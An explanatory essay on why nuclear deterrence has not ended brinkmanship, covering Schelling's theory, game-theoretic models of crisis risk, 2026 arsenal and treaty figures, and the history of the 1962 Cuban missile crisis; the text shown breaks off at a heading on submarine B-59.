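# Why nuclear deterrence has not ended brinkmanship, and what this implies for deterrence in the age of AI

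## What is nuclear brinkmanship, and why is it a puzzle?

Nuclear brinkmanship is the practice of deliberately raising a shared risk of nuclear war to make a rival back down first. A government can do this by putting its forces on alert, blockading a rival's ally, or sending troops where they may clash with the other side's. After any of these steps, nobody can be certain of stopping further escalation. The word seems to date from 1956, when Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, used it to criticize Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, according to History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*. The theory came a few years later, chiefly from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 wrote of "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war".

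Brinkmanship is puzzling because governments risk a war that they know would ruin both sides. A war between two well-armed nuclear states would be negative-sum, meaning that the combined losses would exceed any gains. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed the statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in 1985. Five nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and the presidents of China, Russia and the United States reaffirmed it in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Yet weeks after the 2022 statement, Russia, one of the five, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and its president and other officials went on to issue a series of nuclear threats.

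Rivals can fear the same disaster and still want opposite things. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalled a scholar of nuclear strategy telling him that he had thought of conflict and common interest as essentially separate until he read the book. A nuclear crisis involves both. Washington and Moscow both wanted to avoid a war over Berlin, but each wanted the other to back down. This helps explain why political disputes persist despite nuclear weapons. It is harder to see how a state could use such weapons to win a dispute.

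### The vocabulary of nuclear threats

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening to make whoever takes it lose more than they gain. NATO's promise to defend Poland deters Russia if Russia's leaders conclude that they would lose more by attacking than Polish territory is worth to them.

Compellence means using a threat to make a rival do something, or undo something it has already done. Schelling proposed the term in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In one of his examples, from June 1945, French troops had occupied a province in northern Italy and refused to leave. President Truman got them to withdraw by telling Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they did.

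Compellence is usually harder than deterrence, and Schelling explained why with an example of two drivers. If one parks across the road, the other must decide whether to crash. But a driver who wants a parked car to move has to drive at it too fast to stop in time, so that only the other driver can prevent the collision. For the same reason, a side making a compellent threat often has to start doing harm and continue until its rival complies. It must be able to withstand the consequences for that long.

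Credibility is how strongly the target believes that the threatener would carry out the threat. Schelling illustrated this with a film scene in which a pirate puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The captive says nothing because both of them know that a dead man can't tell the pirate anything.

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile submarines hidden at sea provide one, because an attacker cannot find and sink them all at once. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which each of two rivals has a second-strike capability against the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for much of the Cold War. Two states can be in this condition without having agreed to anything.

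Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. Two states that keep all their bombers on open airfields have very little crisis stability, because whichever attacks first could destroy the other's bombers on the ground.

MAD makes the pirate's problem worse because the captive can also kill the pirate. Robert Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) treats this as the central difficulty of deterrence theory. Each state can ensure that the other would lose more in any war than it could gain. But a state that carried out this threat would be destroyed too, and its rival can work that out. The two capabilities ought to cancel out, leaving neither side with leverage.

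Schelling pointed out that a state that cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war may still credibly threaten to do something that *might* lead to one. No government would trade its cities for a disputed island, but it might accept one chance in several hundred of losing them if the island mattered enough and it expected its rival to back down first. A side's resolve is how much risk or loss it will accept before it gives way, and bargaining theorists work out when such a gamble is rational.

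Brinkmanship does not require reckless leaders, though critics have often read the theory that way. In Powell's account, each side faces a series of terrible choices between backing down and holding on a little longer at somewhat greater risk. Leaders may hate every step but take it because they would hate backing down more. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, which Powell cites, fits this account. Leading American officials believed that nuclear war could come without either side deliberately starting one, and they knowingly accepted some risk of it.

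### Three routes to nuclear war

Brinkmanship has force only if a war that neither side wants could really happen, so it matters how one might begin.

A government could start a nuclear war deliberately, because it expects to gain by attacking or to lose less than by waiting. MAD discourages the first kind of attack because no gain would outweigh the devastating retaliation a leader expects. It also weakens the case for preemptive attack, meaning an attack to forestall a strike thought imminent, because striking first would not save the country from retaliation.

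Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its rival. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a release from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. But if Pakistani commanders had read the strikes as the start of a campaign to destroy their nuclear force, they would have had to decide whether to use the weapons before losing them, and India's conventional raid would have caused a nuclear crisis. Under MAD, India has a reason to be careful about such targets, but it still cannot be sure how Pakistan will interpret the strikes.

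Accidental escalation comes from a malfunction, a false alarm or an unauthorised act. If a warning system falsely reports incoming missiles and a president believes the report, the threat of retaliation cannot stop him from firing, because he thinks he is retaliating. The threat also does little to deter an officer from launching without orders if he no longer cares about the consequences.

So MAD directly affects only the deliberate route, though it affects the others indirectly. Fear of nuclear war gives leaders a reason to stay out of crises, where misreadings and false alarms are most dangerous. And a force that can survive an attack does not have to fire in a hurry. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an early article on accidental war, wanted forces that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights began to flash. But survivable forces help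 in this way only if governments use the extra time, and a government that plans to launch on warning gives up much of that time.

Brinkmanship works as a threat because accidents and misreadings could still start a nuclear war. If deliberate attack were the only way into one, and MAD ruled it out, raising the risk would frighten nobody. Powell concedes that Schelling's work was mainly theoretical and offered no systematic evidence that events could slip out of control in the way his argument requires, but Powell thinks later research on nuclear command did much to fill the gap. Trachtenberg has been warier. According to a policy roundtable from RJISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, he warned against treating inadvertent war as an abstraction, given how much strategic thought rests on the idea. If leaders keep better control in a crisis than Schelling's theory assumes, brinkmanship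 is safer but also closer to a bluff.

### What the record since 1945 supports

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no two nuclear powers have fought a full-scale war against each other. Defenders of deterrence can point to these two important facts.

William D'Ambruoso makes a strong recent version of the case in *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence* (2023), written for Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy. He argues that the war in Ukraine shows deterrence working. Russia invaded a country that had neither nuclear weapons nor an alliance with a nuclear power. It did not openly attack any NATO member, even though weapons from NATO countries helped slow and sometimes reverse its advance, and striking those supplies at their source would have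 had obvious military value. NATO also limited its response, and both sides acted as though the war could still escalate out of control.

Deterrence has not ended crises, threats or limited fighting. Examples include the nuclear threats over Ukraine and the four-day conflict of May 2025, in which Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the May 2025 fighting a rare instance of conventional conflict among nuclear powers.

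Small challenges persist partly because no government can define in advance every act that would bring retaliation. Schelling compared the resulting tactics to those of a child told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades without going deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. No single step seems worth a punishment. A state can probe a commitment in the same way, and claim that the intrusion was an accident if it meets resistance. Some scholars go further and argue that stability at the nuclear level makes smaller conflicts safer to start, a claim known as the stability-instability paradox. D'Ambruoso answers that he sees no evidence that Vladimir Putin thinks a limited war with NATO would be safe.

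The peaceful record does not prove that deterrence kept the peace, because successful deterrence looks the same as a rival that never meant to attack. D'Ambruoso credits the peace to a tradition of non-use as well as to mutual vulnerability and the fear of uncontrolled escalation. A moral taboo against nuclear weapons could restrain even a leader who had no fear of retaliation. The memory of the Second World War may also have helped, and so may the fact that both superpowers came out of that war with much of what they wanted. We have no Cold War without nuclear weapons to compare with the one that happened.

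Eighty-one years is also a short period for estimating the risk of such a rare event. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since 1945, the probability of reaching 2026 without one would be 0.99^81, or about 44 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would be about 19 per cent. The record is therefore good evidence against a very high annual risk, but weak evidence about whether the risk was tiny or moderate, or whether good judgement or luck prevented war. Statistical comparisons of nuclear and non-nuclear rivals can provide somewhat better evidence.

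### Arsenals and treaties in late 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the standard annual survey, estimates that they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

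The country figures come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally whose current estimates are for the start of 2026.

| State | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
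| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |

These figures are estimates, and rough ones for some countries, because most nuclear states publish almost nothing about their stockpiles. The world total has fallen far below its 1986 peak of about 70,300 warheads, with most of the reduction in the 1990s. It still falls slightly each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. The number available for use rose by roughly 130 during 2025.

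China's nuclear arsenal is growing fastest. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes three new missile silo fields, longer-range missiles for China's submarines and a forthcoming class of submarine. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The paper considers this growth feasible but uncertain, since the projection seems simply to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. It also notes that American agencies have overestimated China's growth before. A 1984 study projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's own estimate was still in the low 200s in 2020. Perry World House's description of three nuclear "peers" is premature on warhead numbers, since 1,000 would be about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile. In Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted*, Tong Zhao, a specialist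 on Chinese nuclear policy, attributes the build-up largely to a belief in Beijing that China's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness.

The treaties have meanwhile lapsed. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not accept. He wanted a treaty that included China, and China refused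 to join one. The two countries also no longer declare the official data that the treaty required, so outsiders know less about how many weapons are ready for use.

At Shenzhen the three presidents also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set out no steps towards limits. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), called this useful but "woefully insufficient". Kimball, who advocates disarmament, points out that the same three states, with Britain and France, have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without any tangible results on arms control.

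## How can it be rational to risk a war that nobody would choose?

Schelling called a threat to raise the risk of war "the threat that leaves something to chance", and he explained it with two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. A climber who wants something from the other could threaten to jump, but the rope would take both of them over, and as History News Network points out, a suicidal threat is hard to believe. Walking towards the edge is more believable. His companion knows that he doesn't intend to fall, but each step makes it more likely that he will slip.

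Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* that if the cliff edge is clearly marked and the footing is firm, neither climber can frighten the other by going near it. The threat depends on loose pebbles and gusts of wind. In a crisis, the equivalents include officers who exceed their orders, ships that collide and false warnings of attack. *We haven’t got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023), a game-theoretic study of the Cuban missile crisis, describes brinkmanship as "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". A president who orders a blockade does not control what a frightened submarine crew will do when it meets one.

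### How much risk a rational leader would accept

Set the value of yielding at 0. Let v be what a side gains by prevailing instead of yielding, and let D be what it loses if the crisis ends in war. If it holds out and runs a risk r of war, its expected payoff is

(1 − r) × v − r × D

Holding out is better than yielding as long as this is above zero, which means r must be below v/(v + D). If v = 1 and D = 99, the limit is 1 per cent. So a leader who understands that war would be ninety-nine times as bad as winning would be good can still rationally accept a risk of war below 1 per cent.

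This assumes that the rival will yield if disaster does not come first. If the chance of the rival yielding is only 50 per cent, and the leader will otherwise have to back down after running the risk, he should accept at most about a 0.5 per cent risk of disaster.

Powell defines a state's resolve as this maximum risk. He counts the gain from prevailing (w), the loss from submitting (s) and the loss from disaster (d) separately, which gives (w + s)/(w + d). The two formulas are the same if v = w + s and D = d − s. His version shows more clearly that a leader may be resolute because he wants the prize or because he dreads the humiliation of losing it.

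A brinkman therefore has to create a risk greater than his rival will accept but less than he will accept himself. If Washington would accept a 5 per cent risk of war and Moscow 2 per cent, a blockade that carried a 3 per cent risk would make Moscow back down, but at 1 per cent Moscow could hold out. Nobody can set the risk that precisely, though, and neither side knows the other's limit.

The formula also does not specify whose gains and losses count. Dixit and colleagues note that Kennedy knew a weak response in October 1962 would hurt the Democrats in the coming congressional elections. This raised v for Kennedy, but most of D would have fallen on people who had nothing to gain from his party's success.

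### The game of chicken

In the calculation so far, only one side makes a choice. Game theorists usually model both sides' choices with the game of chicken, in which two teenagers drive straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. The table gives each side's payoffs, A's first, for a version in which winning is worth 1, backing down alone is worth −1 and a crash is worth −10 to each side.

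| | B concedes | B defies |
|---|---|---|
| **A concedes** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A defies** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A should concede if it is sure that B will defy, because losing 1 is better than losing 10, and defy if it is sure that B will concede. The game therefore has two equilibria (outcomes in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone) where one side wins and the other backs down. The payoffs don't determine which side wins, so each has a reason to look as though it has already decided to defy.

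The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. Suppose B defies with probability q. A can expect −q from conceding and (1 − q) − 10q from defying, and these are equal when q is 0.1. In general, q = W/(W + C − L), where W is the gain from winning, L the loss from backing down and C the loss from a crash. If each side defies one time in ten, neither can do better by changing its strategy, and they crash in one game out of a hundred, even though both are rational and know each other's payoffs completely.

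In 1973 the game theorist John Harsanyi offered a more plausible interpretation than a president choosing at random. Each side may know exactly what it will do, but its rival cannot see its reasons, so its behaviour looks random only from the outside. On this reading, the 10 per cent represents B's uncertainty about A.

Chicken still leaves out the gradual increase in risk as the climber moves toward the edge. The drivers choose only once, and they are certain to crash if neither swerves. In a nuclear crisis, both sides can refuse to back down, survive, and decide again the next day, when the danger is somewhat greater.

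### Why hidden resolve makes the risk real

Suppose that A will accept a 5 per cent risk of war, B will accept only 2 per cent, and both know this. B knows that A will always go further, so holding out would put B in danger with no hope of winning. B therefore gives way at once or never makes the challenge, and there is no crisis. Powell shows that this remains true even if neither side knows the other's exact limit, as long as both know whose is higher. Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, use a different model, in which a defender can answer a challenge by conceding, responding in kind or escalating, and similarly find that limited conflicts never occur when both sides have complete information.

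So a brinkmanship crisis requires doubt about who is more resolute. Powell compares it to an auction in which the two sides bid with risk instead of money. The side willing to accept more risk wins, but both run the risk that the loser accepted before dropping out. If each side thinks it is probably the more resolute one, both will start bidding. As the crisis goes on, each learns that the other is more resolute than it had thought, until one backs down or they lose control of events.

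The two sides can't settle this by bluffing. Suppose a government doesn't know whether its rival's leader would accept a 1 per cent risk of war or a 5 per cent risk. Either kind of leader can give a warlike speech, which carries little risk, and either might order an alert that carries a risk of 0.1 per cent. Only the tougher leader would take a step that carries a 3 per cent risk, so only that step reveals much about him. The risk has to be real, because if leaders could secretly make the step safe, the softer one would take it too and the government would learn nothing from it.

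Speeches may matter more than this argument implies. In Trager's (2010) model, from *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threatened state can build arms, find allies or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. These extra options allow even "cheap talk" to change what one government believes about another's intentions. A hostile demand may drive the target to arm itself, so a leader who does not mean it has some reason to keep quiet. Words can therefore convey some information about intentions in a crisis, but they may also frighten the target into attacking.

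A state's resolve is the largest risk of war it would accept if that were sure to bring victory. In an example of Powell's, each rational state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent, because running more risk makes the other side only somewhat more likely to quit first. The risk is greatest when it is hardest to tell which state has more resolve, and it falls when one side clearly has more.

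Powell also cites the economist Barry Nalebuff, who found that the total risk in such a model doesn't depend on how fast the danger grows, because rational states drop out sooner when it grows faster. This result relies heavily on leaders knowing how fast the danger is growing.

Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, found that the more resolute state may not prevail in a crisis, and that greater resolve can even make a state less likely to prevail. In his 2003 model, a state always holds out longer the more resolute it is. But it also gains from a reputation for toughness and loses if its rival has one, so a less resolute state can still outlast a more resolute one that it underrates. According to the 1988 paper, reducing misperception may also destabilise a crisis. Perfect knowledge of the balance of resolve would prevent a crisis, but a partial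 improvement could convince a state that had been ready to give way that it has a chance of prevailing.

### Why rivals do not settle beforehand

If both governments expect a crisis to be dangerous, they would seem better off making a deal before it starts. The political scientist James Fearon posed this problem for wars in general in a 1995 article. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would suffer losses worth 20 in the fighting. War is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each side, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than 30. The greater the losses from war, the more divisions both would prefer to fighting. If each side's losses would far exceed the value of the whole territory, as in a nuclear war, either would rather hand over all of it than fight.

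Fearon thought many familiar explanations of war, such as the absence of a world government, don't show why states fail to reach these deals. He gave three reasons why even rational leaders could fail to reach them.

One reason is that states have private information about their strength and determination. A state that seems strong or determined can demand a larger share, so every state has a reason to exaggerate, and its rivals find it hard to tell honest statements from false ones. This is the problem in Powell's auction.

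Another is the commitment problem, where a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them can't be trusted to keep it later. It often arises when power is shifting. A rising state might promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but nothing would hold it to the promise, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. In 1962 the Soviet government said its missiles in Cuba were purely defensive. Dixit and colleagues report that Khrushchev was planning to use them in November to force a settlement over Berlin, so Kennedy was right not to rely on such assurances.

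The same difficulty affects the side that gives way. A threat works only if the other side believes that complying will end the danger. If the Soviets had believed that Kennedy could not restrain generals like Curtis LeMay, who still wanted to attack Cuba after Moscow agreed to remove its missiles, they would have seen nothing to gain by withdrawing them. The loss of control that makes a brinkmanship threat believable also makes the promise to stop less believable.

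The last reason is that some stakes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, since governments can usually add something else to the bargain. The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 supports his view. Moscow withdrew its missiles, and Washington promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy insisted on keeping the agreement about Turkey secret, which suggests that the two sides could trade missiles more easily than they could share the appearance of victory.

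Fearon was explaining wars that governments decide to fight. In a nuclear crisis, the same obstacles can be dangerous even if neither government would ever choose war, because they prolong the confrontation, and the longer it lasts, the more likely an accident or an unauthorised act becomes.

### Thirteen days as a game of chicken

Dixit and colleagues tried to quantify this process by modelling the Cuban missile crisis as a game of chicken with thirteen steps, one for each day from 16 to 28 October 1962. Each day, each side can concede or defy. If both defy, there is some chance of nuclear disaster. If disaster doesn't happen, the game continues the next day with a higher risk.

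A side gains 1 by winning and loses 1 by backing down. Neither side knows how much the other would lose in a nuclear war. Each considers the other's loss equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, so it sees a one-in-ten chance that the other would rather have the war than back down and will therefore never concede.

The economists solve the game backwards, starting with the last day, when disaster is certain unless someone concedes. They work out how bad a side must consider war before it would concede that day, then use that threshold to calculate the one for the day before, and so on back to 16 October. The table shows some of the results from *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019), an earlier version of the same paper.

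| October 1962 | Assumed chance of disaster that day if neither side concedes | A side concedes if war would cost it more than | Chance that each remaining side concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 9.9 | 1.5% |
| 19 | 5% | 6.9 | 14.0% |
| 22 | 10% | 4.3 | 14.3% |
| 24 | 20% | 2.9 | 18.2% |
| 26 | 50% | 1.8 | 22.7% |
| 27 | 75% | 1.4 | 21.4% |
| 28 | 100% | 1.2 | 16.0% |

The last column shows that the chance of a concession falls in the last two days, even though the danger keeps growing. The sides that fear war most have already given up, so those still playing are tougher on average. A long crisis is therefore a bad sign. It also suggests that two governments that held out until late October were either very determined or slow to see how dangerous the situation had become. Dixit and colleagues consider both possible.

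Their headline estimate is much less reliable. They put the "cumulative" probability of disaster at 58 per cent, and say that we should be thankful the crisis ended as it did. But multiplying their own daily figures through from 16 October gives a chance of disaster at the outset of about 16 per cent, because one side usually gives way during the first week. In fact, neither side conceded before 28 October, and the same daily figures imply that two sides holding out until then would have had a 96 per cent chance of disaster. Either the world was extremely lucky or, more likely, most of those days were safer than the model assumes.

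Dixit and colleagues call the daily probabilities informed guesses. On the day the blockade began, Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at 20 per cent, and the middle of their range is based on that estimate. But he was presumably talking about the whole crisis, whereas the model applies the figure to that day alone. Daniel Ellsberg, who served on one of the working groups during the crisis, and his immediate superiors thought at the time that the risk was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He later decided that they had been wrong, because they hadn't known how far the leaders were losing control. Still, if the true figure had been 0.1 per cent a day, the total risk over thirteen days could not have exceeded 1.3 per cent, however stubborn the two sides were.

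The assumed costs of war are also strange, because the most cautious leader in the model thinks nuclear war would be only ten times as bad as winning would be good. By Powell's formula, that leader would accept an 18 per cent risk of war. Dixit and colleagues tried maximum costs from 5 to 20 and found that the results changed little, but even at 20 the most cautious leader would accept a risk of nearly 10 per cent, far more than the leader with v = 1 and D = 99 would accept.

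The model also has Khrushchev deciding each day from 16 October whether to concede, which he could not have done because Kennedy kept the discovery of the missiles secret until his television address on the 22nd. More than three-quarters of the 16 per cent comes from those first seven days. The model demonstrates well how two rational governments could get from a small gamble to a very large one, but it is a poor measure of the danger in 1962.

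### Does the larger arsenal win?

In the simplest version of brinkmanship, the number of warheads should hardly matter once both sides can destroy each other. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argued in 2013 that it still matters because it affects resolve. If the side with more weapons would suffer less in a nuclear war, its D is lower and it can accept more risk. With v = 1, a side with D = 49 would accept a 2 per cent risk of war, twice as much as a side with D = 99. Neither side has to believe it could win a nuclear war in any meaningful sense.

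Kroenig tested this on 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises, drawn from the International Crisis Behavior database. He found that states with nuclear superiority were more likely to achieve their goals.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann published a study with contrary findings in the same year. They examined more than 200 compellent military threats, such as those demanding territory, made between 1918 and 2001. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann accepted that nuclear weapons may help deter attacks, but found no sign that they help with compellence. Their explanation is close to Schelling's problem with the pirate. Carrying out a nuclear threat for a modest gain would do the threatening state so much harm that the target does not believe the threat.

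The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Kroenig compared nuclear states that had different numbers of weapons, and counted a state as successful if it got what it wanted from a crisis, which may only have been to keep what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only demands for a change, many of which came from states without nuclear weapons. Kroenig could be right that superiority helps in the few confrontations between nuclear states, even if Sechser and Fuhrmann are right that nuclear weapons are poor tools for extortion. But 52 pairings is a small sample, and states do not enter crises at random. A weaker state that expects its rival's advantage to be decisive will probably avoid the crisis, so the case won't appear in the data.

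The Cuban missile crisis also leaves open whether nuclear superiority helps in a crisis. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962, and the Soviets withdrew. But Kennedy doubted that the advantage meant much, since the Soviets could already do enough damage, and several of his senior advisers later wrote that it had given them no comfort. Other officials at the time thought it helped. Superiority could also have influenced Khrushchev even if nobody in Washington relied on it.

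The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald suggest that the answer varies from crisis to crisis. They sort nuclear crises into four kinds, by whether either side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. Leaders can control escalation better if they have firm command of their weapons, understand each other's red lines, can communicate, and keep conventional fighting away from nuclear forces.

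| Kind of crisis | Incentive to use nuclear weapons first | Leaders' control | Main nuclear danger | What tends to decide the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | High | Little | Conventional forces | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | High | A deliberate first strike | Conventional forces at first, nuclear forces if it escalates | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
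| Brinkmanship | Weak | Low | Events getting out of control | Resolve | Cuba, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Strong | Low | Both | Nuclear forces | A possible US–North Korean crisis |

Schelling's theory describes only the brinkmanship crises in this scheme. At Doklam, where Indian and Chinese troops faced each other over a disputed border area, there was little chance of events slipping out of control, and neither side had much nuclear risk to manipulate. In the Kargil war, Pakistan had reason to threaten to use nuclear weapons first because its conventional forces were weaker, and India kept its troops on its own side of the line that divides Kashmir to avoid provoking Pakistan. Kroenig counts India's success there as evidence that nuclear superiority gives a state an advantage in crises. Bell and Macdonald reply that India was winning the ground war and that nobody could have been sure in 1999 whose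 nuclear force was better.

Bell and Macdonald think their typology may also explain the conflicting statistics. If Sechser and Fuhrmann's data contain mostly stability-instability crises, nuclear weapons should make little difference in them. If Kroenig's data contain more staircase and firestorm crises, nuclear superiority should help. This is plausible, but it remains a conjecture until someone classifies the crises in both datasets. Bell and Macdonald applied their typology to four cases, one of them hypothetical.

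Classifying a crisis also takes a good deal of judgement. Bell and Macdonald put the Cuban missile crisis in the brinkmanship category despite the huge American advantage in weapons, chiefly because a first strike would not have prevented Soviet retaliation and Kennedy saw no benefit in one. A historian who thought Kennedy's more hawkish advisers might have prevailed could reasonably classify it as a firestorm instead.

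## What happened in nuclear crises from Cuba in 1962 to the present?

Leaders have often started nuclear crises expecting little danger, and junior officers thousands of miles away have then added dangers that no leader chose. The Cuban missile crisis is the best documented case. In Schelling's theory, by contrast, a government knowingly creates some danger and leaves the rest to chance.

### Cuba, 1962

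Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, decided in May 1962 to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. An American-backed invasion had failed at the Bay of Pigs the year before, and Khrushchev thought it was a trial run. In *Blundering on the brink*, Radchenko and Zubok (2023) conclude from recently declassified Soviet files that he wanted to deter another invasion. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey and Italy, and he feared that China would use the loss of Cuba to challenge his leadership of the communist world. Dixit and colleagues give more weight to his plans for Berlin. President Kennedy wanted the missiles out, if possible without a war.

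The Soviet plan depended on hiding the missiles until they were ready. A Soviet marshal visited Cuba disguised as an agricultural expert and reported that palm trees would conceal them. Officers who later surveyed the sites from the air found that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart, but their warning apparently never reached Khrushchev. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, kicked a Soviet adviser under the table when the adviser began to tell Khrushchev that American spy planes would see the missiles.

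Khrushchev expected to present Kennedy with missiles that were already in Cuba, not to engage in brinkmanship. He boasted to Fidel Castro's brother Raúl that Kennedy would do nothing about them. In *Nuclear Folly*, the historian Serhii Plokhy argues that the Bay of Pigs had persuaded Khrushchev he could bully the young president.

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. Many of his advisers wanted to bomb the missiles. He chose a naval blockade instead, which he called a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war, and announced it on 22 October. On 24 October the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and long-range missiles, went to DEFCON 2, the last stage of alert before war. Washington took the risks of both the blockade and the alert deliberately. According to Air & Space Forces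 Magazine, the alert made Khrushchev believe that the United States was preparing to attack the Soviet Union itself, and this softened his position.

Washington didn't know how large those risks were. According to The American Scholar, the CIA believed there were 4,000 Soviet troops and technicians in Cuba, when there were about 42,000. American intelligence never detected the Soviet nuclear warheads, which were on the island from 4 October to 1 December, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). Some were for short-range tactical weapons intended for use against an invading army. A photograph taken from an American plane on 25 October, published by the Naval History and Heritage Command, shows a launcher for one of these weapons, a rocket that could also carry a conventional warhead. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, learned only in 1992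 that the tactical nuclear warheads had been in Cuba. The advisers who favoured an invasion did not know that American troops would have landed within range of them.

It is unclear whether Soviet troops in Cuba would have fired their tactical nuclear weapons. Anatoly Gribkov, a general who had helped to plan the deployment, said in 1992 that the commander in Cuba had authority to use them if the Americans landed and he lost contact with Moscow. Radchenko and Zubok doubt this. They report that the Soviet leadership debated the question on the night of 22 October and ordered the commander not to use any nuclear weapon without Moscow's permission. Their account makes the crisis look somewhat safer than it did in the 1990s. But the weapons had no electronic locks, and nobody knows whether officers under American attack would have obeyed the order.

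Another gap in American knowledge probably helped to keep the peace. The Soviets stored the warheads for their medium-range missiles 70 to 300 miles from the launchers, and would have needed 14 to 24 hours to bring them up by truck. Kennedy didn't know this and couldn't rule out that some missiles were ready to fire, which gave him a strong reason not to bomb them. Radchenko and Zubok think the hawks would have had a better argument for bombing if they had known how far away the warheads were. This example makes Powell's finding that better information can destabilise a crisis seem less strange.

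### Saturday, 27 October

On the morning of 27 October, a Soviet missile battery shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Senior Soviet officers on the island had given the order without asking Moscow. In his report to Khrushchev, translated in the Wilson Center's collection *Blundering on the Brink*, Malinovsky presented the attack as a way to stop the Americans from photographing more bases. According to Radchenko and Zubok, he showed no awareness that it might start a war. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that the United States would bomb the responsible battery if a U-2 was shot down, but Kennedy decided to wait.

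The same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace over Chukotka, across the Bering Strait from Alaska. Its pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, had lost his way on a flight towards the North Pole to sample the air for radioactivity. Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down, and American fighters to protect him. The American squadron had gone on higher alert that week and replaced its conventional weapons with nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles, according to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*. Officials in Washington feared that Moscow would mistake the flight for a final reconnaissance before an attack. Maultsby got home, but a routine mission that nobody had thought to cancel had nearly caused a fight between Soviet fighters and nuclear-armed American ones.

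Khrushchev also received a message from Castro that day. Castro asked that, if the Americans invaded Cuba, the Soviet Union launch a nuclear attack on the United States before it could strike first. Khrushchev, who had sent the missiles to protect Cuba and prevent a war, was appalled.

### What happened aboard submarine B-59?

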